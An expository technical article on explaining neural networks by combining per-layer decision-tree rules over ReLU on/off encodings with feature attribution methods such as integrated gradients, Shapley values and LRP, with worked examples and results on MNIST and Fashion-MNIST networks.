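# Combining layer-by-layer rules with feature attribution to explain a neural network

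## Background: layers, rules and attribution scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training program sets the parameters by fitting the function to examples, such as 55,000 images of handwritten digits, each paired with the correct digit. The trained function takes the pixels of a new image and returns a digit. Anyone with the network's file can read every parameter, but there may be millions of them, all unlabeled, so a person who reads them still cannot tell why the function returned 3 for one image and 8 for another.

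One way to explain a neural network is to describe its behaviour in logical rules (IF these conditions hold, THEN the answer is this class). *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first such method to 1988. Another way is feature attribution, which became popular about a decade ago and gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for how much it contributed to the result. The two lines of research have mostly stayed separate. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, excludes rule extraction for whole networks. Some researchers combine the two by writing rules over the units inside one layer of a network, then using attribution scores to connect those units to the input.

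### What a layer computes

Most work on rules deals with feedforward networks, in which numbers pass from the input through a series of layers to the output. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$. For unit $k$, with inputs $a_i$, weights $w_{ik}$ and bias $b_k$:

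$$a_k = f\Big(\sum_i a_i\,w_{ik} + b_k\Big)$$

The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A very common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, 2017) calls a ReLU active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) calls these states ON and OFF.

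Each unit is ON for some inputs and OFF for the rest, so it acts as a crude classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. Mouton and Davel took this view from *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), by Davel and colleagues, which treats a layer as a set of such classifiers working together. Writing 1 for each ON unit and 0 for each OFF unit, in a fixed order, gives a string that Mouton and Davel call the binary encoding of the input at that layer. A layer of $w$ units has $2^w$ possible encodings. In the first layers, nearly every training image has its own encoding, while near the output most images of the same class share one.

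A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a first hidden layer with units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a second with a single unit $g$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

The class is positive when $g$ is ON and negative when $g$ is OFF. For the input A = (2, 1), $h_1 = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, so $g = 1 + 2 - 1 = 2$ and the class is positive. For B = (2, 3), $x_1 - x_2$ is −1, so the ReLU sets $h_1$ to 0. But $h_2$ is 4 and $g$ is 3, so B is also positive. For C = (0.8, 0.5), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0.3. Their sum is less than 1, so $g$ is OFF and C is negative.

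| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | First-layer encoding | $g$ | Second-layer encoding | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | positive |
| B = (2, 3) | 0 | 4 | 01 | 3 | 1 | positive |
| C = (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | negative |

A and C have the same first-layer encoding but different classes, which Mouton and Davel call a duplicate encoding. This can happen because an encoding records only whether each unit is ON, not how strongly it is activated, and here A and C differ in the strength of their activations.

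### Rules whose conditions are hidden units

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question and each path ends in a class. In the best-known use, the questions are about the input ("is the patient over 60?"), but in a layer rule they are about the states of the units in one layer. In one possible tree for the first layer of the small network, the first question is whether $h_1$ is ON. If it is, the class is positive. If it is OFF, the next question is whether $h_2$ is ON, and the class is positive if it is and negative if it isn't.

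Any tree flattens into IF-THEN rules, one for each path:

- IF $h_1$ is ON THEN positive.
- IF $h_1$ is OFF AND $h_2$ is ON THEN positive.
- IF $h_1$ is OFF AND $h_2$ is OFF THEN negative.

Another way to write the same thing is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions hold: IF at least 1 of {$h_1$ is ON, $h_2$ is ON} THEN positive, ELSE negative. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also allow "exactly" and "at most". This format is no shorter for two units, but it is much shorter for larger sets, since "at least 5 of these 10 units are ON" replaces 252 separate combinations of five units.

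M-of-N rules also suit how a unit computes. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and, in effect, compares the sum with a threshold. If several weights are nearly equal, how many of those inputs are present matters much more than which ones. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes how Towell and Shavlik's 1993 extraction algorithm uses this by grouping similar weights, replacing each with the group's average, dropping the groups that make little difference, and retraining.

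In the small network, the rule for two OFF units always holds, because $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ when both are OFF. The rule for $h_1$ ON classifies A correctly and C incorrectly. Any rule that uses only the ON and OFF states of this layer must give A and C the same class, but a condition on the value of a unit can separate them. "IF $h_2 > 1$ THEN positive" classifies A and B correctly and does not apply to C. It holds for every input, since $g$ is above zero whenever $h_2 > 1$, whatever the value of $h_1$. CRED, a tree-extraction algorithm from 2001, uses conditions on values. ON/OFF conditions are less precise, but they keep thresholds out of the rules.

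### Reading the units, or only the answers

Researchers usually define rule extraction as Craven did in 1996, as the task of taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is comprehensible "yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior" (quoted in Hailesilassie, 2016, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*). In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle classified the methods by how much they use the network's internals. Their terms are still used, and *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling networks into compact form for small devices, divides the field the same way.

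Decompositional methods find a rule for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then chain these rules together until only input features remain. Fu's KT algorithm, for example, treats every value coming into a unit as true or false and separates the positively weighted inputs from the negatively weighted ones. It then finds sets of positive inputs that are enough to switch the unit on by themselves, and works out which negative inputs must be absent for the unit to still switch on.

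The same reasoning applies to $g$, counting ON as 1 and OFF as 0. One unit alone gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which is not enough, while both together give 1. The rule is therefore IF $h_1$ is ON AND $h_2$ is ON THEN positive, with negative for everything else. It classifies A correctly but gets B and C wrong. These errors come from the assumption that trained units take only discrete values, not from the reasoning itself. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list this assumption as common to decompositional methods. It was tolerable for the sigmoid units of the 1990s, whose outputs run from 0 to 1 and are often near 0 or 1. But the output of a ReLU has no upper limit, and at B the value of $h_2$ is 4.

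The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that with $n$ true-or-false inputs, each of which may appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, there are $3^n$ combinations to search. KT reduces this to $2^n$ by separating positive from negative inputs, but that is still far too many to search for a few hundred pixels. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes the same problem in the newer layer-by-layer methods, which search more cleverly but typically scale only to very small networks.

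Pedagogical methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. TREPAN, by Craven and Shavlik, sends inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree from the pairs. Such methods work the same way however many hidden layers the network has, so Hailesilassie, in a 2016 review, thought them more promising for deep networks. Of the fourteen algorithms in that review, only DeepRED, a decompositional method, was built for a deep network. However, pedagogical rules don't describe how a network works internally, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways will get the same rules. A third category, eclectic methods, examines the network's units but produces rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

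Layer rules fit this scheme a little awkwardly. In older decompositional work, a rule over hidden units was an intermediate step that the algorithm later eliminated by substitution. Researchers who combine rules with attribution often keep such a rule as the final explanation. Mouton and Davel also build a tree from binary encodings by using a standard tree-learning program to fit it to examples, without using the network's weights. This is TREPAN's procedure with hidden states in place of inputs.

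Whatever the method, one has to ask how closely its rules match the network, and that is a different question from whether the rules are correct. For a rule $r$, a network $N$ and test inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ with true classes $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x^{(j)}) = N(x^{(j)})\big]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x^{(j)}) = y^{(j)}\big]$$

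$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. On the three inputs A, B and C, the 1-of-2 rule agrees with the small network twice, so its fidelity is 2/3. If the true class of C is positive and the network gets it wrong, the rule's accuracy is 3/3. The rule then classifies better than the network but describes it imperfectly, so fidelity is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know what the network does.

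*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, gives a realistic example. The model to explain was a large ensemble of trees with an accuracy of 0.851. A single tree of depth three, fitted to the ensemble's predictions, agreed with the ensemble on 92.1% of held-out cases. A deeper tree would agree more often but be harder to read. Nearly every method in this field involves this trade-off.

### Attribution scores

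An attribution method explains a target, which is usually the network's output for one class but can be any number the network computes, including the value of a hidden unit. The target's value at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is $F(x)$. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. The score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$.

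The cheapest method multiplies each feature by the slope of the target in that feature's direction. This is gradient times input, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, discuss as an improvement on using the slope alone:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues also explain what is wrong with gradient times input. An OFF unit has a slope of zero, but the fact that it is OFF may matter a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, and the only feature must be responsible for the change. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so gradient times input gives that feature a score of 0.

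Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

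Occlusion does without slopes. It replaces one feature by its baseline value and records the change in the target:

$$\phi_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) replaces one feature at a time with a baseline of zero. Other researchers cover a whole patch of an image with grey, and the size of the patch considerably changes the resulting attribution map.

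Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the value of the target when only the features in the set $S$ are present; the simplest way to make a feature absent is, again, to set it to its baseline. Then:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

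The bracket is the change in the target's value when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ features. The score is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings. Computing it exactly requires the target's value for all $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so programs estimate the score by sampling.

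Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards through the network. It gives the output unit a relevance equal to its own value. That relevance then goes to the units that fed the output, each receiving a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the same happens at every layer down to the input. If $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ and the sum in the denominator runs over all the units $m$ feeding it, then unit $i$ in the layer below receives

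$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\,w_{ik}}{\sum_m a_m\,w_{mk}}\;R_k$$

and the relevance that arrives at an input feature is its score, $\phi_i = R_i$. In the LRP literature such a formula is a "rule". There is an ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, a γ-rule, which favours positive contributions, and several more. These have nothing to do with IF-THEN rules. An LRP rule is a recipe for passing scores backwards, and it has no conditions and no class at the end.

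For ReLU networks, LRP's ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input if the denominator includes the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues showed why. With the bias included, the denominator for an ON unit is the unit's value. One step of the recipe multiplies by that value and the next divides by it, which leaves the input times the product of the weights along each path, or the input times the gradient. An OFF unit has value zero and receives no relevance. This form of LRP therefore also gives a score of 0 in the one-feature example above, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that avoid the problem. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the formula printed here, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but the scores equal gradient times input only for networks without biases. The choice affects the small network because two of its three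 units have a bias of −1.

The table compares the methods on the function $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues give the results for two of the methods, and the other entries come from the formulas.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
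| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LRP (ReLU network without biases) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients credits only $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the input. Occlusion gives both inputs full credit because removing either one brings the minimum to 0, so its scores add up to twice the change they are supposed to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that the choice between their answer and Shapley's is somewhat subjective.

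The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients of (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. These assumptions have a large effect in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

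### What rules and scores each leave out

A rule that identifies hidden units only by number can have perfect fidelity and still explain nothing to its reader. The rule IF $h_1$ is OFF AND $h_2$ is OFF THEN negative is always true of the small network, but a person who had never seen the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ couldn't interpret it. These formulas are short enough to show that $h_1$ measures how far $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and $h_2$ measures how far their sum exceeds 1. Units are harder to interpret in a network for 28-by-28-pixel digits, where a first-layer unit has 784 weights and a fifth-layer unit depends on the pixels only through four layers of other units.

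Attribution has the opposite problem. For input B, with $g$ as the target, any of the methods above returns one number for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$. A reader can't tell from these numbers that $h_1$ was OFF and that all of $g$ came through $h_2$. Zhang and colleagues rank attribution below rules in explanatory power for roughly this reason. A heatmap is only a mask over the input, and the person looking at it has to supply the explanation "the network chose this class because of that part".

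Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, give an example of what the mask leaves out. An ordinary LRP heatmap for the class "basketball" in an image classifier marks a single set of relevant pixels. When they split the relevance at an intermediate layer, they found separate patterns for the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. The ordinary heatmap cannot show that a pixel on a player's shirt is relevant because of the outfit pattern. Their method uses attribution twice, first from the output to groups of hidden units and then from each group to the pixels.

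The simplest way to combine rules with attribution is to replace the scores between the output and the hidden layer with a rule, and keep the scores between the hidden layer and the pixels. This is a small technical change because many attribution methods work as easily on a hidden unit as on an output, as Zhang and colleagues note. It is less clear what the attribution target should be when a rule includes five units and requires two of them to be OFF.

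## A decision tree for every layer, with input maps attached

The most direct way to combine rules with attribution is to give every hidden layer its own decision tree and attach a picture of the input to every question in the tree. Mouton and Davel proposed this in 2022. A reader could see at what depth the classes become easy to separate and use the pictures to find out what each question is about. The idea works only if the ON and OFF states of a single layer carry enough information to classify an input, and there is good evidence that they often do.

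### Layers as classifiers

*DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, by Davel and colleagues, studies ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. The researchers recorded the share of each class's images that turned each hidden unit ON. In an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, most units in the first two layers were ON for some images from several classes. After a few more layers, a typical unit was ON for virtually all the images of a class or for none of them.

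They measured the change by counting encodings. If $n$ of the $N_c$ images in class $c$ share an encoding at layer $l$, then

$$H(c,l) = -\sum_{n} \frac{n}{N_c}\ln\frac{n}{N_c}, \qquad P(c,l) = e^{H(c,l)}$$

where the sum runs over the encodings that occur. The perplexity $P$ is 1 if the whole class shares one encoding, 2 if the class splits evenly between two, and $N_c$ if every image has its own. On test images, of which there are about 1,000 per class, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the last ones, as long as the network was deep and wide enough.

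The way these networks learn helps to explain the pattern. A training program changes each weight according to its effect on the error, and a unit that is OFF passes no effect on. Davel and colleagues derived the change to the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$:

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta \sum_{s} a_i^{(s)} \sum_{p} \Big(\prod_{w \in p} w\Big)\big(y_p^{(s)} - z_p^{(s)}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $s$ runs over the images that turn both units ON, and $p$ runs over the routes from $k$ to an output that pass only through ON units. The product multiplies the weights along a route, and the last bracket is the remaining error at the output where the route ends. So only the images that turn a unit ON change its incoming weights, and images with larger remaining errors affect the update more. Each unit comes to specialise in a subset of the images.

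To find out how much the states alone reveal, the same researchers built three classifiers from each layer. The first used only states. With $p_{nk}$ for the fraction of class $n$'s training images that turn unit $k$ ON, and $s_k$ for the state of unit $k$ (1 or 0) on a new image, it chose the class with the highest value of

$$P(n)\prod_k p_{nk}^{\,s_k}(1-p_{nk})^{1-s_k}$$

The second classifier used each unit's value before the ReLU, and the third used values for ON units and states for OFF units. On a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers, the third classifier was the most accurate in the first layer. In the later layers, all three were nearly equal and matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy, so knowing how strongly a unit was ON did not improve accuracy there. The result held approximately for sigmoid units, counted as ON when their output exceeded 0.5, although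 values did slightly better than states in the deeper layers.

However, a product over 100 units is no easier to read than the network, whereas a decision tree that uses nine of those units might be easier.

### From encodings to a tree

Mouton and Davel build the tree for a layer in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its encoding at that layer.
2. List the distinct encodings and label each with the class of most of its images.
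3. Drop every encoding that belongs to fewer images than a chosen threshold.
4. Fit a decision tree to the remaining list, using the states of the units as features.
5. At every question in the tree, draw one heatmap for the images with the unit ON and one for the images with it OFF.

For the fourth step they use CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm from 1984. It starts with the whole list and picks the unit whose state best separates the classes, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It measures a group's impurity with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the group. The index is 0 if the group contains a single class. Entropy would work equally well, according to Mouton and Davel's conference slides. They weight the classes equally and do not limit the tree's depth.

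Each encoding appears in the list once, however many images have it. An encoding shared by 3,000 ordinary threes therefore counts as much as the encoding of one badly drawn three. Without a threshold, much of a tree may deal with unusual images.

The small network from the previous section can serve as a test, with D = (3, 1) and E = (0.2, 0.3) added to the points A, B and C. In the first layer, A, C and D have the encoding 11, B has 01 and E has 00. Encoding 11 is labeled positive because two of its three points are positive. Encoding 01 is also labeled positive, and 00 is labeled negative. CART therefore needs only one split, which assigns the positive class if $h_2$ is ON and the negative class otherwise.

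This tree classifies four of the five points correctly and gets C wrong. It also classifies the encoding 10 as negative, although none of the five points has that encoding. The input (2, −2) does, since $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 0$, but $g = 4 + 0 - 1 = 3$, so the network classifies it as positive. A tree built this way describes the network on inputs like the training data, but other inputs may produce encodings that the tree misclassifies.

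### Size and accuracy

Mouton and Davel trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on both image sets, with 100 or 20 units per layer for MNIST and 100 or 40 for Fashion-MNIST. They used 55,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and trained each network until it classified every training image correctly. They used the ten-layer networks for the trees, training each network from three random starting points and averaging the results. The table gives their figures for MNIST with 100 units per layer. "Questions" are the points at which the tree splits, and the accuracies are for test images.

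| Layer | Distinct encodings | Questions, no threshold | Accuracy | Questions, threshold 100 | Accuracy | Questions, threshold 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% | no tree | – | no tree | – |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% | no tree | – | no tree | – |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% | 6 | 61.05% | no tree | – |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% | 9 | 94.79% | 7 | 75.58% |
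| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% | 9 | 96.41% | 9 | 92.08% |
| 6 | 342 | 10 | 97.84% | 9 | 96.88% | 9 | 96.65% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% | 9 | 97.28% | 9 | 95.75% |

A decision tree needs at least nine yes-or-no questions to separate ten classes, because it starts with one leaf and each question adds another. From layer 7 on, the trees need only nine questions about a layer of 100 units, even without a threshold, and their accuracy is almost the same as the network's.

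The first layer's tree, by contrast, has 4,682 splits on only 100 units, an average of about 47 per unit. It classifies every training image correctly but only 89.6% of test images, so it has largely memorised the training set.

A threshold makes the trees in the middle layers much smaller. In layer 4, dropping encodings with fewer than 100 images reduces the encodings from 5,236 to 80 and the questions from 33 to 9, and lowers accuracy by three percentage points. But a threshold that is too high removes whole classes. A tree with six questions has seven leaves, so it can predict at most seven different digits, which explains most of the fall to 61% in layer 3. The tree with seven questions in layer 4 has the same problem. In layers 1 and 2, every encoding has fewer than 100 images, so no encodings remain to fit a tree to.

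These figures also show a limitation of the method. The smallest trees come from layers where most of the sorting is already done. Davel and colleagues concluded that the deepest layers of such networks mainly pass along an existing classification, so a reader learns little from layer 10's nine-question tree about how the network distinguishes a 3 from a 5. Layers 2 to 4 do more of the sorting, and their trees have 1,341, 184 and 33 questions respectively.

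The tree's choice of units is also somewhat arbitrary. In the deep layers, many units are ON for nearly all of one class and OFF for nearly all of another, so CART could often have used a different unit with the same result. Its choice of a unit also doesn't establish whether later layers rely on that unit.

### Images that share an encoding

Two images of different classes may share an encoding, as A and C do in the small network, and then the tree must get one of them wrong. Mouton and Davel found no such pairs among the training images at any layer of the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer. With 20 units per layer, they found many in the first layer and few in the last. Fashion-MNIST networks with 100 units per layer had a few in the first layer and almost none from the third layer on.

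They inspected the images involved and found three kinds of case, with these examples from the fifth layer of their narrow ten-layer networks:

| Images sharing an encoding | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| A few odd images and a large part of another class | four 5s with 3,221 3s | one shirt with 2,189 trousers |
| A few odd images and a small group from another class | one 7 with 45 1s | one coat with 53 shirts |
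| Odd images from several classes | two 2s with two 3s | two T-shirts, one shirt and one dress |

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Mouton and Davel think there is a spectrum from typical to odd images, and that visual overlap between classes plays a large role.

The network classifies the four 5s correctly, as it does all its training images. Their fifth-layer activations must therefore differ from those of the 3,221 3s. Since the encodings are identical, the difference can only be in how strongly the units are ON. The same is true of A and C.

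The two examples work slightly differently. Mouton and Davel's networks have biases in the first layer only. After that layer, doubling all of a layer's activations doubles every later value and leaves the class unchanged, so the 5s must differ from the 3s in the proportions between their activations. In the small network, $g$ has a bias of −1, so the total activation matters too.

### Agreement with the network

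Mouton and Davel measured how often the trees gave the correct label but did not report how often the trees agreed with the network on test images. They inferred close agreement from similar accuracy, which is weaker evidence because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

For the training images the distinction doesn't matter. The network classifies all of them correctly, so the tree's training accuracy is also its fidelity. For the test images the published figures only set limits. If the network's accuracy is $a$ and the tree's is $b$, they agree least often when their errors never fall on the same image, and then

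$$\text{fidelity} = a + b - 1$$

The layer-10 tree for MNIST is 97.8% accurate and the network is about as accurate, so they must agree on at least 95.6% of test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks with 100 units per layer are only 88 to 89% accurate and the trees for their deeper layers are about the same, which guarantees agreement on only about 76% of images. The true figure is probably much higher, since the tree and the network work from the same hidden layer and are likely to misclassify the same odd images. Comparing their predictions would be an easy way to check.

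Another way to deal with the problem is to label the encodings with the network's own predictions. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) did this three years earlier in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. They also fitted decision trees to the ON and OFF states of one layer, but kept only the paths on which every training input led to the same prediction. They then passed selected rules to a solver, a program that tries to prove a rule for all inputs or find an exception.

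### From average images to attribution maps

Each heatmap that Mouton and Davel published is the average of the training images in one branch of the tree, not an attribution map. The tree for the last hidden layer first splits on unit 66, and the average of the images that turn it ON looks like a 0. The next split is on unit 20, and its two heatmaps average only images for which unit 66 is OFF. Each later split likewise applies only to the images that reach it, so its heatmaps show how it divides those images. In the tree for the fifth layer, two of the heatmaps clearly show particular odd images, because without a threshold the tree has branches just for them.

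An average image shows which images reach a branch, but not which pixels the unit responds to. Any other unit that divided the images the same way would have the same two heatmaps, even if it depended on different pixels. This matters most in the deep layers, where many units divide the images by class.

Mouton and Davel write that the heatmaps "can readily be swapped out" for maps from SHAP, DeepLIFT or LRP, but they didn't test any of these replacements. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Swapping the maps would be technically simple, but it would require choices that average images don't.

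The first choice is which of the unit's values to explain. The value before the ReLU works better than the output because its sign shows the unit's state: positive when the unit is ON, and negative or zero when it is OFF. The output of an OFF unit is zero, and many methods then attribute nothing to the inputs. The table gives integrated gradients for two units of the small network, with the baseline (0, 0).

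| Input and unit | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the output | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the value before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1), $h_2$ is ON | 4/3 and 2/3 | 2 and 1 |
| B = (2, 3), $h_1$ is OFF | 0 and 0 | 2 and −3 |

For B, the scores in the last column explain why $h_1$ is OFF. The first feature raises the unit's value by 2 and the second lowers it by 3. The scores for the output show neither effect.

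The usual baseline, a black image, is a poor choice for digits. Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a pixel that is black in both gets a score of zero. If unit 66 responds to the empty middle of a 0, the map can't show it. An image from the opposite branch of the tree can serve as the baseline instead. The unit is then ON for one image and OFF for the other, and the scores add up to the difference between its two values, so they show which pixels account for the change.

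For a single image, one would follow its path through the tree and draw one map for each question on the path, or at most nine maps in the last layer. A map for a whole branch would require combining the scores of many images, and averaging scores has its own difficulties.

Such maps link the pixels to a unit but not the unit to the class. The tree is supposed to supply that second link, and one can check it by computing how much of the output's attribution passes through the unit. The formula comes from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends integrated gradients to hidden units. The share of feature $i$'s score that passes through unit $k$ is

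$$\phi_{i,k} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both slopes taken along the line from the baseline to the input. For the input A, with the value of $g$ before its ReLU as the target, the features score 2 and −1 through $h_1$ and 4/3 and 2/3 through $h_2$. The totals are 10/3 and −1/3. An ordinary map would show only these totals, and $x_2$ would appear to matter little. In fact it has a sizeable effect through each unit, and the two effects nearly cancel.

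*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses a version that requires less computation. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a hidden unit by the slope of that unit with respect to a pixel, then by the pixel's value. Summing the results over a group of hidden channels gives one map per group. These maps have the right form for a layer tree, but the channels come from a different kind of analysis that doesn't use IF-THEN rules.

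### Later work and larger networks

Nobody seems to have published a layer tree with an attribution map at every question. The closest work is by Gopinath and colleagues (2019), who connected rules from layer trees to the input by finding "minimal assignments". They take an input that satisfies the rule and fix all its features at their current values. They then free one feature at a time, as long as a solver can still prove that the rule holds. The features that remain fixed are enough to guarantee the rule, whatever values the others take. This method gives a set of features instead of a score for each, and the set explains the whole rule at once, including any conditions that require units to be OFF.

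They applied the method to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with six hidden layers of 50 units. One rule in its second layer covered 51,704 inputs, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". For one of these inputs, the distance to the other aircraft and two angles were enough to guarantee the rule, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about. But this network has only a handful of input features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and using a solver to check one by one whether each can vary without breaking a rule takes far more computation. For MNIST they mostly sampled images from regions where the solver had proved a rule.

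Other researchers have extended layer rules to other kinds of network. *ERIC* (2020) extracts rules from several layers of a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, after turning each filter's response into a discrete state. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) similarly extracts rules from networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. A decision tree over the rules from all layers reproduced the network's output with high accuracy, and the rules that separated the classes best came from the last layer, much as in Mouton and Davel's digit networks.

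Encodings remain informative in larger image classifiers. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded the states of all the units in a network together. Nearly every image had its own encoding, but images of the same class had similar ones. On MNIST, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the most common class among the training images with the most similar encodings. It was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate across five convolutional architectures.

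Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, went further by using only the last hidden layer. They trained 540 models, including the convolutional network ResNet-18 and small vision transformers, on MNIST and the colour photograph sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the last layer's encodings was about as accurate as the full model in every setting. This held even for smooth activation functions, where they recorded whether each unit's output was positive or negative. The encodings did noticeably worse in shallow or narrow networks.

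They also give a reason why width helps. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. One can split each activation into its average for the unit's state, which depends only on the encoding, and an error. With $d$ units that lean towards the right class, the part of the score that depends on the encoding grows in proportion to $d$. The errors partly cancel, so their sum grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. This fits Mouton and Davel's finding that narrow networks have more encodings shared between classes. But width alone is not enough, since with a single hidden layer, even 4,096 units did not lean clearly enough towards any class.

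These results make it plausible that trees over encodings would work in larger networks. But unlike a tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole encodings, which have up to 1,024 units in the study's standard feedforward networks, and it gives no short rule. A tree for CIFAR-100 would need at least 99 questions to separate the 100 classes, but the actual number is still unknown.

The one attempt to fit a layer tree to a much larger model went badly. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the 2019 method into a tool and tried it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The tool used one intermediate layer to predict whether CLIP would correctly tell a car from a truck, with thresholds on the layer's values as conditions instead of ON and OFF states. The rule for correct answers held without exception on the training images, but CLIP was right on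 67% of the test images that satisfied it.

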